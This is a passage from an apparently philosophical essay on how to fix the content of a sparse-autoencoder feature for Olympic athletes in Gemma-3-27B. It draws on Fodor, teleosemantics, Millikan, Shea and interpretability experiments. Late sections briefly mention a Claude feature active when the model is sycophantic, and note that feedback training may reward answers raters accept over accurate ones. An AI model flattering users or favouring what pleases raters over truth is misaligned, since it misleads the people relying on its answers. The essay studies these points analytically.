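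Part of the evidence that models use English internally depends on the measuring method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same activity in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens assigned much more probability to English than did a method that compares an activation vector with typical vectors for each language. In the later layers, the second method tended to favour the languages of the task. Neither is obviously the right way to identify a model's internal language, and the logit lens by itself can't show that a Serbian sentence passes through English.

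Experiments that alter a model's activity are better evidence about dependence. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. In Llama 2 7B, they copied activity from a prompt asking for the Italian word for "book" into one asking for the Chinese word for "lemon". When they patched an early layer, the model still gave the Chinese for "lemon". When they patched a middle layer, it gave the Italian for "lemon", and when they patched a later layer, it gave the Italian for "book". Patching a middle layer therefore changed the language without changing the concept.

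Dumas and colleagues then averaged the activity from the same word in several input languages and inserted the average at the word to be translated. This improved the translations. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been an unusable mixture, so the result is good evidence for a shared stage. The experiment also concerns how the model processes a word it has read, which makes it closer to the case of feature 4327 than most of the other experiments.

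Other studies also point to shared processing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active when the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, and larger models shared more of this machinery across languages. Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of five languages, and one on only French, German, Arabic and Chinese. In all the 12-layer models, including the one trained without English, the middle layers had the most multilingual features. A shared stage can therefore develop without English, though a model trained mostly on English may still use English where possible.

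Qian and Scherrer separated an English signal from the content of a sentence. They found texts that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. Then they copied the activation vector at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the vector around layers 15 and 16 made the output switch to English. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the vector supplied a general tendency to write in English rather than an English version of the sentence.

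The content of the text began to matter one layer later. In a reading test with four possible answers, patches from the same question in another language gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. Patches from a different question left accuracy at about 26 percent. The English signal also came before the content in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, though the separation was less clear in Llama. These results count against the idea that the English signal is a translation of the text. But Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token's activity, and they caution that other tokens may carry information that the last one lacks.

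The feature's firings on Serbian Cyrillic might depend on Latin script instead of English. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) found that when several models converted words from one non-Latin script into another, pieces of the word in Latin letters often appeared in the later layers before the target script did. In Llama-3.1-8B, activity from five attention heads, components that move information between tokens, was enough to switch Hindi output from Latin letters to Devanagari. No similarly small group produced the reverse switch. If Serbian Cyrillic reached feature 4327 only through Serbian Latin, Fodor's theory would treat the Cyrillic firings as errors, which seems even less plausible than in the case of English. But the paper covers how models write a script, and they may read it differently.

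Some AI agents translate a task into English in their written reasoning and plan in English before they answer. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested what happens when this step is removed. The agents' behaviour became less consistent across languages, in proportion to how much each model had relied on English. The experiment disables the route through English in text that the model writes, but it doesn't show that single features depend on English in the same way.

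Together, the experiments are better explained by a shared stage biased towards English than by literal translation into English. On Fodor's theory, this supports the view that a feature that responds across languages has the content "Olympic athletes". Individual features could still be wired differently, and Karne recorded feature 4327's activity without intervening on it.

### Objections to asymmetric dependence

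Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that a carefully placed microelectrode could probably trigger almost any brain state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The electrode's effect wouldn't depend on whether dogs caused the state, so condition 2 would fail for nearly every brain state. The objection is less hypothetical for a language model because researchers can activate a feature by hand, and often do to steer the model's output. Setting feature 4327's activation to 500 makes it active even if no text about Olympic athletes could activate it.

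One reply is that condition 2 covers only the state's actual causes, and most people have never had electrodes in their brains, but a feature could then lose its content as soon as a researcher activated it directly. A better reply counts only causes that reach the feature through the model's input. This boundary is much clearer for a language model, where all text arrives as tokens, than for a brain. The restriction still allows some unwanted causes, since an automated search might find a meaningless string of tokens that activates the feature through a quirk of the weights.

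Another objection concerns things that nobody can tell apart. People once used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, without being able to distinguish them. If either mineral had stopped causing thoughts of jade, the other would have too. The dependence is symmetric, so under the theory neither mineral qualifies as what the thoughts are about. Jade in general doesn't qualify either, because the law connecting jade to those thoughts would fail along with the laws for the two minerals.

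Reports about real and invented Olympic athletes can be equally hard to distinguish, as can some short sentences in Serbian Latin and Croatian, which may be spelled identically. In such cases, no intervention inside the model could stop one from activating the feature without also stopping the other. A defender could say that laws that always hold or fail together are one law, and that the content covers everything that falls under it. This may be acceptable for a feature, whose content might be "text that presents someone as an Olympic athlete". It is less attractive for human thoughts, because a person can apparently think about one of two things even if they couldn't tell them apart.

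Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) argue in *Robustness without asymmetry* that "the disjunction problem" names several problems, which may need different solutions. One is error, as when a fox makes someone think of a dog. Another is robustness, Fodor's term for the fact that many things can cause a thought without being examples of its content. Often this involves no mistake, as with the question about Fido. As their title indicates, they hold that a thought can be robust without asymmetric dependence.

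This might happen if, as before, dogs changed so much that nobody recognized them. Seeing a dog would no longer make people think of dogs, but questions about Fido still would, and those thoughts would presumably still be about dogs. In a model, feature 4327 might respond to the question of who first ran a mile in under four minutes, because the model associates the question with Roger Bannister. The question could still activate the feature even if we disabled the route by which ordinary reports about athletes activate it. A defender could require a deeper cut that also removes what the model has learned about athletes, but would again need a rule for which cuts count.

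Perhaps the most serious objection is that the theory presupposes meaning. A brain state is a chemical event, and many things should be able to cause it, so why would foxes cause it only because dogs do? The natural answer is that the state means "dog" and that people mistake foxes for dogs. But that answer is circular, because it uses meaning to explain the dependence that Fodor needs to explain meaning.

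For a language model, part of this objection has a good answer. An article about a chess champion might activate feature 4327 only because words such as "champion" and "medal" activate it through some of the same connections that reports about athletes do. The model's weights would explain this dependence, and researchers could confirm it by disabling those connections. They would need to know what the texts mean to sort them by topic, but they wouldn't need to know what the feature means.

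The choice of which step to disable is harder to justify without relying on the feature's content. If Serbian text activates the feature through the English route, the Serbian firings depend on the English ones when we disable the last step of that route, but not when we disable the first. Counting only the first step would avoid treating every Serbian firing as an error. But if we choose that step because we already think the feature represents Olympic athletes in any language, we have assumed the content that the theory was supposed to determine.

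## What training selected a feature for

Experiments on a finished model can show how its parts depend on one another, but not which dependence fixes a feature's content. According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on what evolution, learning or training favoured it for doing. If training shaped feature 4327 to respond to Olympic athletes, its failure to activate on a sentence in Serbian Cyrillic could be a failure to perform that function.

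### Functions that come from history

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise with every beat, so we can't tell which is its function by recording what hearts do. On the historical theory of function, its function is to pump blood, because pumping, unlike the noise, helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why there are hearts today.

A heart keeps this function even after it stops, because the function depends on what earlier hearts did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a person's pineal gland, which can have the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even if it can't secrete any. A brain state can also fail to perform its function, which makes error possible. If its function is to indicate horses, it still has that function on the dark night when a cow activates it. The activation is an error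 and doesn't add cows to the state's content.

A trait can also lose its function. Penguins descend from birds that flew, but their flippers are no longer for flying. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection when deciding what a trait is for. On that view, the later stages of a language model's training would matter more than the early ones in determining a feature's function.

### What the frog's detector represents

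A frog darts its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. In the wild this is often a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter throws. Whether that snap is a mistake depends on what the triggering brain state represents.

| Content | Fly | Small edible beetle | Pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fly" | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| "Food" | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
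| "Small, dark, moving thing" | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Fodor objected in 1990 that natural selection can't distinguish between such contents. If flies and small, dark, moving things always coincided where frogs evolved, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. Martínez shows in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* that the problem remains even when the two don't always coincide, using the example of an imaginary creature that grabs round, orange things, most of which are peaches.

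The same calculation works for the frog. Suppose 100 snaps catch 90 flies and 10 pellets, and each fly adds 5 units of benefit while each pellet subtracts 1. If we describe the state as a fly detector, it has 90 hits and 10 false alarms, and the total benefit is 90 × 5 − 10 × 1 = 440. If we describe it as a detector of small, dark, moving things, it has 100 hits with an average benefit of 4.4, which is also 440. The benefit to the frog gives us no reason to prefer either description.

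The usual reply is that a heart's pumping and thumping also occur together, yet only pumping explains why hearts exist. Selection favours a trait for an effect only if that effect made a difference. This criterion can distinguish properties that always occur together, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because both of the prey's properties made a difference. The frog detected its prey because the prey was small, dark and moving, and the prey nourished the frog because it was food.

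The philosopher Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the state. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never been able to detect nutrients, so selection can't have favoured it for detecting them. Neander concludes that the content is roughly "small, dark, moving thing", so a frog that snaps at a pellet isn't mistaken. Frogs can still make other errors. For example, those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Ruth Millikan, who looks instead at the systems that use the state, concludes that the content is "frog food".

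Neander adds a condition to deal with the distality problem, which arises because the visual system responds to the light a fly reflects as well as to the fly. Selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the fly, not the other way round, so the state represents the fly rather than the light.

Fodor later objected that selection cannot distinguish properties that necessarily occur together. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so no animal could have benefited from responding to one property without the other, although we can think about them separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that two properties with the same causal powers are arguably one property under two descriptions, and that selection can distinguish properties whose causal powers differ.

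A content such as "fly or pellet" raises a different issue, because frogs evolved without pellets. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga discusses a dragonfly that hunts mosquitoes and notes that Fodor could equally have chosen "mosquito or flying pig". Artiga agrees with Kim Sterelny that excluding such contents is the general problem of "grue", which theories of content do not have to solve on their own. "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic" would be a similar case if a model's training data contained no Serbian Cyrillic. But if the data contained even a little, training could in principle have favoured one content over the other.

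### From natural selection to gradient descent

A language model has no ancestors. Its developers use gradient descent to adjust a single set of weights in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts the next tokens in some text, the loss measures how poor the predictions were, and an algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Most defenders of teleosemantics accept that learning can create functions, so the absence of reproduction doesn't by itself rule out functions in a model.

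In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network that learned to assign credit scores from millions of old cases. The same initial network could have learned to assess political affiliation if it had been trained on different examples. Their example is about the output of a whole network, whereas feature 4327 is a single direction inside one.

We can describe how training affects a direction. Let a be the activity along the direction at some token, L the loss on the tokens that follow, and w the weights in earlier layers. Ignoring the other ways in which those weights affect the loss, one step of training changes the activity on the same text by about

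Δa ≈ −η × ∂L/∂a × ‖∂a/∂w‖²

Here η is a small positive step size, and the last factor, which can't be negative, measures how strongly the earlier weights influence the activity. The activity therefore rises if more of it would have reduced the loss, and falls if less of it would have. Suppose the text is about a skier, and activity along the direction makes the word "medal" more probable. If "medal" comes next, the step increases the activity on this text and usually on similar texts.

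Training reinforced a direction for tracking Olympic athletes if the direction responded to text about them during training and this improved predictions often enough to explain why the direction is there now. If activity accompanies such text but never affects a prediction, the derivative of the loss with respect to that activity is zero, so the activity, like the noise a heart makes, has no function.

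Neander's restriction also supports the reading "text that presents someone as an Olympic athlete", because training can't have favoured a feature for distinguishing real athletes from invented ones where the text gives no sign of the difference.

### Whether Serbian Cyrillic belongs to the function

The historical case for a narrower content is that Serbian Cyrillic was rare in training, making up less than a tenth of a percent of the text by the web estimates given earlier. If developers had deleted every Cyrillic report about Olympic athletes before training, the direction would probably have turned out much the same, so its successes in Cyrillic explain almost nothing about why it exists. If a feature never responded to Cyrillic at all, Neander's principle seems to imply that it can't have the function of doing so.

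But functions are usually more general than the circumstances that produced them. Few ancestral hearts beat at high altitude, yet the heart's function is to pump blood, not to pump blood at low altitude. The features Karne tested also usually fired on Serbian Cyrillic, so most of them probably had some sensitivity to it that training could reinforce. If all renderings reach the feature through a shared stage, training on each English report about an athlete strengthened a connection that Cyrillic reports also use.

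Even so, "malfunction" may be too strong. Our lungs can't take in oxygen under water, but nothing is wrong with them, and taking in oxygen is still their function. Serbian Cyrillic may likewise be a condition in which feature 4327 can't perform its function. If so, we can describe the feature's content without making an exception for Serbian Cyrillic.

Training might also have selected against feature 4327 firing in Serbian Cyrillic text. If the feature promotes English words such as "Olympic", as the similar feature in Gemma-2-9B does, firing there could make those words more probable when the next word is in Cyrillic. Training would then have weakened the response, and the feature's not firing would be neither a malfunction nor a missed opportunity.

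Researchers could investigate this by measuring ∂L/∂a on the Cyrillic sentences that the feature misses, preferably at several points in training. A negative value would mean more activity would have improved the predictions, so the feature's response was too weak. A positive value would mean training was pushing the activity down. A value near zero would mean training on these sentences did little to push the activity in either direction.

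Without such measurements, the historical approach supports the broader content for a feature that often fires on Serbian Cyrillic, because the occasional times it doesn't fire need no separate explanation in terms of its function. If a feature never fires on Serbian Cyrillic, the approach doesn't clearly determine its content.

### Dretske's learning period as an experiment

In 1981, Dretske proposed a learning period during which a teacher corrects the learner's mistakes. By the end, only horses cause the state, and if a cow causes it afterward, that is an error. He later held that a state represents what learning recruited it to indicate.

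It is hard to say when such a period ends for people, but for a language model it ends when the developers stop changing the weights. A strict version of the proposal still fails, because feature 4327 almost certainly fired on some unsuitable texts throughout training.

Fodor's main objection concerns cases that did not come up during the learning period. Perhaps the learner never saw a cow on a dark night then, but one would have caused the state if it had appeared. In that case, the learner acquired a connection with horses or cows on dark nights, so a later cow on a dark night that causes the state is not an error. Listing the actual training examples doesn't answer the objection, because they fit both "horse" and "horse or cow on a dark night".

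A defender can reply that the teacher would have corrected the learner. This reply distinguishes whether the cow would have caused the state at first from whether learning would have preserved that response. We can only speculate about either question for a person, but researchers can investigate both in a language model by resuming its training.

Researchers could make three copies of the model and train each further on different text. The first would train on Serbian Cyrillic reports about Olympic athletes, the second on Serbian Cyrillic text with all sport removed, and the third on the first copy's reports in Latin script, to control for the effects of extra training. The researchers would then measure feature 4327's score in each copy on new Cyrillic sentences about Olympic athletes and about other subjects.

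| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The feature fires after training on Cyrillic text without sport | The model had trouble reading Cyrillic, and the feature needed no examples of its own |
| It fires only after training on Cyrillic reports about athletes | Training recruited the feature for a new rendering |
| It stays silent while a different direction begins to respond | The model did not extend the feature to Cyrillic |

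The first result would be the best evidence that the feature's content was "Olympic athletes" all along. The second would be weaker evidence, because enough training might recruit the feature for almost anything. Another copy, trained on reports about chess champions, would provide a comparison. If the feature quickly extended to athletes in Cyrillic but gradually stopped firing on chess champions, training would be correcting both the Cyrillic misses and the chess false alarms.

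The earliest changes in the experiment are the most informative, because after much extra training the feature may have new content. The researchers would also need to check that the old dictionary still reconstructs the altered model's activity.

Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them towards magnetic north, and so down to the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet can draw them upwards to their death. This is an error if the magnets indicate oxygen-poor water, but not if they indicate magnetic north. Dretske argued in 1986 that an animal avoids this ambiguity if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, because the content of its internal state then can't be a fixed list of more immediate causes. Barry Loewer objected that the list is still fixed, because learning ends at death. The list of token sequences that activate a model's feature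 is also fixed while the weights are frozen, but continued training can add to it.

### Following features through training

A historical claim is easier to test if researchers can observe the history. Fitting a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint, or saved version of a model, doesn't work well for this because each autoencoder numbers its features differently and learns a partly different set, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains.

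*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for several checkpoints together, to find which features are shared and which are unique to one checkpoint. The paper applies it to pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including the model Pythia after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Replacing the model's activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction mostly raised the prediction loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

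Early in training, features often detected specific tokens. Later features detected grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs, and features kept becoming more abstract even after the model's accuracy levelled off. A feature for Olympic athletes might begin as a detector for the token "Olympic" and only later respond to the topic. If recent selection determines a feature's function, this early history would not make "Olympic" the feature's content.

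*Learning to Read Out* instead studies the weights that turn the final activity vector into a score for each possible next token. Its dictionary gives each feature a separate vector at every checkpoint, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature affects the scores there. This makes it possible to follow the same feature as it appears or fades. The method could show when a model began to group Latin and Cyrillic word pieces in its output, but not when a feature at layer 40 began to respond to athletes in Cyrillic text.

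Other researchers work backwards from a feature to the training text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate what would happen if one training example z had counted slightly more. If f is any smooth measure of the model's behaviour, the estimated rate of change is

−∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here θ̂ stands for the trained weights, L(z, θ̂) is the loss on the example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If f were feature 4327's average score on Cyrillic sentences about Olympic athletes, the formula would show whether English sports reports had raised that score. A large effect would suggest the feature has one function across languages. However, the derivation assumes training reached a minimum of the loss, and the formula describes small changes around the finished model, not the course of training.

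*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how individual training examples shift 75 selected autoencoder features that bear on whether a model treats a request as harmful. The researchers measure how an update changes the model's activity vector and use the encoder's weights to convert this into changes in the features. The method counts a feature as unaffected if it was inactive before the update. This would be a serious limitation in the Serbian case, because an update that moved feature 4327 from far below its threshold to just below it would count as no change. Researchers should measure the score before applying the threshold.

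*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) uses a more controlled design. Every word in its training data has two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, and the researchers study how a model comes to connect them. A version with two scripts could vary how often each script appears and track when, or whether, one feature comes to respond to both. Outsiders cannot properly trace this history for Gemma-3-27B because they lack its full training text and intermediate checkpoints.

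### A feature fitted after training

Researchers fitted the dictionary that contains feature 4327 after Google had trained the model, so the model's training never adjusted the feature's encoder weights or threshold. If that training selected anything, it selected a direction in the model's activity and the connections to and from that direction.

The dictionary was also trained, and a rare rendering contributed little to its training objective. The model might therefore respond to the athlete in Cyrillic without the encoder detecting it. One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about these problems, calls this mismeasurement, to distinguish it from misrepresentation by the model. To tell the two apart, researchers could train a simple classifier on the model's raw activations and check whether it detects Olympic athletes in the Cyrillic sentences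 that the feature misses.

Another commenter doubts that training selects individual components. A network could recognize objects perfectly with a component for "horse or night cow or submarine" if other components resolved the ambiguity. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the loss, whereas natural selection mostly acts on whole animals. But many directions share the same weights, so adjusting weights individually doesn't by itself guarantee that any direction has its own function.

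### Swampman

The best-known objection to historical theories comes from a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, creates an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, talks and behaves just as Davidson would. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on these theories nothing in his brain represents anything.

If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of Gemma-3-27B, feature 4327 would fire on the same sentences and every experiment on the finished model would give the same result, but the feature would have no content. The feature does have content in a downloaded copy of Gemma, because the copy's weights derive from the trained model.

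Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with an imaginary car that a storm assembles in a junkyard. It is identical to his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, though we might call it broken. Millikan and Neander add that a theory of content describes what representation really is, as chemistry describes what water is, and that our intuitions about imaginary cases can't refute it.

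On Nicholas Shea's more moderate view, Swampman has no settled contents at first but can acquire them by learning from successes and failures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies this view to language models. The randomly produced Gemma could also acquire settled contents if someone continued to train it. Even before that training, an auditor could use its features just as well as the originals, because a label can predict when a feature will fire regardless of the feature's history.

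### Text and the world beyond it

Even with the right history, a language model might only have functions that concern text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the internal states of a model trained on text can be about things in the world. On their account, a state is about a thing only if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning favoured the state for carrying that information.

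They argue that an indirect connection is enough for the first requirement. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have learned about it from others. Similarly, journalists who watched or investigated a race wrote the reports that shaped the model.

The immediate function of a language model is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on which token comes next. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a skier won gold, a model that predicts "gold" has predicted correctly. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière thought this function was not enough by itself for a model to refer to the world. Their case for reference relied mainly on later training, in which people rank a model's answers partly for truthfulness. An answer that misstates the result of a race then fails a standard that depends on what happened in the race.

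In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière are somewhat more favourable to prediction alone. They tentatively suggest that it can be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games, where a model that predicts moves can develop states that track the position on the board. They also allow that a model's contents may be "alien", dividing up the world differently from human concepts.

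The argument from human feedback faces a version of Fodor's objection. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Their beliefs are usually true, so training might have favoured accurate answers or merely answers that raters accept. The argument also applies only to states that this later training preserved because they helped the model answer accurately, and nobody has shown that feature 4327 is one of them.

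Critics dispute the conclusion more generally. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that any reference in a language model is derivative, because it comes from the way people use language to deal with the world.

Settling this dispute wouldn't show whether the feature's content excludes a rendering of the Serbian sentence about Krezel. "Olympic athletes" and "text about Olympic athletes" both apply to the Cyrillic sentence, provided that Paralympians count as Olympic athletes.

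### Error as bad prediction

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is a dialogue between the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen. Wentworth describes an image generator that receives a noisy picture of a cow at night and turns it into a horse. Interpretability researchers mostly look for activity that occurs if and only if horses are present. They could therefore overlook the generator's real horse vector, or conclude that it represents several unrelated things, when it represents horses and is sometimes wrong.

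Petersen presents teleosemantics as a solution to the disjunction problem. Wentworth turns it into a research programme in which researchers examine what training optimized a vector for, as well as what the vector does. He doesn't necessarily endorse the theory, but presents it as proof that the problem is tractable by methods that go beyond correlation.

Petersen also notes a difficulty with language models. If a model writes that the earth is flat, we call this false, but the model may have predicted its text very well and so made no mistake by the standard of its training.

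A commenter proposes instead that an error is a bad prediction, not a failure of purpose. Suppose someone sees a cow at night and a "horse" neuron fires. If the person then expects brown fur or black and white spots with equal probability, the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night". If they confidently expect a horse and a flashlight reveals a cow, they were wrong. The commenter wants this account to apply even to distinctions with no bearing on survival, such as telling stars from comets. Wentworth said that a related comment, which held that beliefs are about future observations, was much closer to his own view.

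On this account, it is a mistake for feature 4327 to fire on an article about a chess champion if that leads the model to predict "Olympics" where the article has "tournament". Researchers could test for this by switching the feature off and checking whether predictions improve. The test needs no training records and would work equally well on the randomly produced copy of Gemma.

But the quality of a prediction doesn't always match the accuracy of the representation behind it. A model can correctly identify an Olympic athlete and still predict badly because the athlete has, unusually, taken up chess. It can also misidentify someone and predict the next word correctly by luck. Averaging over many texts reduces the effect of these accidents. But in next-token training, average prediction error also determines which responses gradient descent strengthens. The two accounts would then often agree.

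They can still disagree about rare cases that had little influence on training. Another commenter suggests counting a response as a malfunction if future selection would remove it. By this standard, if a person stops responding "horse" to cows at night after a friend points out the cow's horns, the earlier response was a malfunction. Researchers could apply the same standard to feature 4327's silence by continuing to train the model on Serbian Cyrillic. But the answer would depend on the training they chose, and what a feature represents now should not depend on what researchers do with the model later.

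## What the rest of the network does with a feature

When feature 4327 fires at layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B, about 20 layers remain before the model outputs a token. These layers can respond to the feature's activity, for example by making the word "medal" more probable. Several theories of content rely on such effects. These theories also suggest activating the feature by hand on the Cyrillic sentence it missed, to see what the later layers do.

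### What the users of a signal need

Millikan calls the systems that respond to a signal its consumers. The consumer of the frog detector's signal is the mechanism that controls the tongue. On her view, a signal's content is the condition under which its consumers succeed in the way that explains why earlier consumers of the same kind survived. Snapping kept ancestral frogs alive when it caught food, so she concluded that the signal represents the presence of frog food. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, explains the reasoning. A signal exists to guide its consumers, so its content should be the information they need, and controlling the tongue doesn't require information about which visual cues led to the signal.

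A signal can have this kind of content even if it is unreliable. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Suppose only 5 of every 100 slaps coincide with a real predator. Diving helps only in those five cases, and those cases explain why beavers still respond to the slap. The slap therefore means danger, although its precision is 0.05. It would still mean danger if beavers also failed to notice most predators, because its content depends on what makes diving useful after a slap.

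The consumers of feature 4327 are the later layers that respond to its direction, and their response succeeds when it improves the model's predictions. Suppose these layers make words for "medal" more probable in whatever language the text uses. This helps if the text is about Olympic athletes, so the feature's content is "Olympic athletes", even if the feature often fails to activate on text about them in Serbian Cyrillic. But if the layers always promote the English word "medal", they make predictions worse in Serbian text. Their response then succeeds only if the text is about Olympic athletes and in English, which suggests the narrower content "Olympic athletes, in English".

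Neander objected that Millikan sets too many conditions for success. A male hoverfly that chases a female leaves descendants only if she is fertile and lives long enough to lay eggs. His brain state would then represent a fertile female who will live that long, and he would be wrong whenever he chased one that a bat was about to eat. In the same way, promoting "medal" helps only if the journalist didn't write "podium". The philosopher David Papineau replies that only the consumer's own task counts, which for the frog's tongue is catching insects. Bergman doubts that this is enough, because no other system in the frog ensures that the insects aren't poisonous.

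However, the theory as Bergman presents it excludes some conditions. Signals come in families, such as the frog's states for flies in different positions, and a condition is part of a signal's content only if it differs between members of the family. The frog needs oxygen to catch a fly in any position, so none of these states represents oxygen. If the later layers use every topic feature poorly on text in Serbian Cyrillic, then "not in Serbian Cyrillic" is also a shared condition and not part of any topic feature's content. Even "in English" would be excluded if every topic feature promoted only English words. To show that feature 4327 has a narrower content, researchers would therefore have to compare it with other topic features.

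### Information that explains success

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics combines effects with information. Its main condition, as Harding summarizes it in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, is that a component represents a property if it carries information about the property and this information helps explain how the system performs a task. The system must perform the task robustly because selection or learning has stabilised that behaviour. Predicting text clearly qualifies for a language model. Harding is less sure about tasks that a user sets in a prompt, since the model may never have been trained to perform them.

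Feature 4327 probably carries information about several things. When it fires, the text is more likely to be about an Olympic athlete, to be a news report, and to contain a person's name. On Shea's account, the feature represents the information that explains the model's success. If the later layers respond by raising the probability of "medal", the connection with athletes explains why this works. The connection with news reports explains much less, because few of them mention medals.

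Shea's account also counts against "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic". If that were the content of feature 4327, the feature would be in error when it fired on a mention of an Olympic athlete in Serbian Cyrillic. But on Shea's account, misrepresentation should help explain why a system fails. If these firings improve the model's predictions, the model would be succeeding because of its supposed errors.

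Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why a theory might need both information principles, which concern what causes a state, and use principles, which concern what the state causes. Information principles work well for perception, as with a neuron that responds to edges, but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use principles work better for abstract concepts, but they often don't settle which of several possible contents a state has.

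Among interpretability methods, training a classifier to detect a property in a model's activity tests whether the activity carries that information, while causal tracing tests whether the model uses it. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the model's activity on "The Eiffel Tower is in" so that the model no longer outputs "Paris", then restore the original activity in one place at a time to find where doing so brings the answer back. They have also changed the weights at such a place so that the model puts the tower in Rome. The edited model generates advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers adds that the method treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which suggests that it finds something tied to words rather than a concept shared by English and French.

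How the network uses a feature can also be misleading about what kind of thing the feature is. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it makes the model talk obsessively about the bridge, so it is natural to conclude that the feature represents the bridge. Another feature is active when the model is being sycophantic. But people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so Chalmers suggests that this feature may correspond to a disposition to flatter and not to a concept. If activating feature 4327 made the model write about athletes, the feature might represent the topic of the text or only prompt the model to write about athletes next.

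Information can also be present without being usable. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains information about what an object is, but the rest of the brain can't use it without much more processing. Similarly, a classifier might detect the athlete in Gemma's activity on the Cyrillic sentence even though the later layers don't use that information.

### Harding's criteria and interventions

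Harding turns these ideas into a procedure for language models. The procedure divides a model into an upstream half, which converts an input s into an activation vector h(s), and a downstream half, which converts that vector into the output. For feature 4327, the upstream half ends at layer 40. The researcher also chooses a task, with a measure of how good each output is, and a property Z, such as whether the text is about an Olympic athlete. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that the activity represents Z:

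1. **Information:** the activity across the task's inputs carries information about Z.
2. **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the activity on a particular input can misrepresent Z.

Harding sees the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and acknowledges that they do little to single out one content. Chalmers considers the third criterion a test that any theory of content should pass, rather than something that helps determine content.

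To test whether the activity carries information about Z, researchers train a probe, a classifier g that estimates the probability of each value of Z from h(s). If the probe does well on texts it was not trained on, the activity carries that information. Feature 4327's score is a weighted sum of the activity, so it can serve as a crude probe.

To test for use, researchers remove the information and see whether the output suffers. Nobody knows exactly how the downstream half reads the information, so Harding uses many successful probes as stand-ins for the ways it might do so. An "ablate" intervention has four steps:

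1. Train several probes for Z, of a kind that the downstream half could plausibly implement.
2. Change the vector h(s) to a new vector a(h(s)) that makes every probe less certain about Z.
3. Check that probes for other properties, such as language and grammar, still give nearly the same answers.
4. Run the downstream half on the new vector and see whether the output gets worse in the way that losing this information would predict.

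The second step measures uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no property to which a probe assigns probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If a probe assigns a probability of 95 percent to a text being about an Olympic athlete, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. At 50 percent it is 1 bit, the maximum. At 5 percent it is 0.29 bits again, because the probe now assigns 95 percent to the text *not* being about an Olympic athlete. Setting feature 4327 to zero could move the probability toward 50 percent or toward 5 percent, so it isn't necessarily an ablation in Harding's sense and might instead replace a true representation with a false one.

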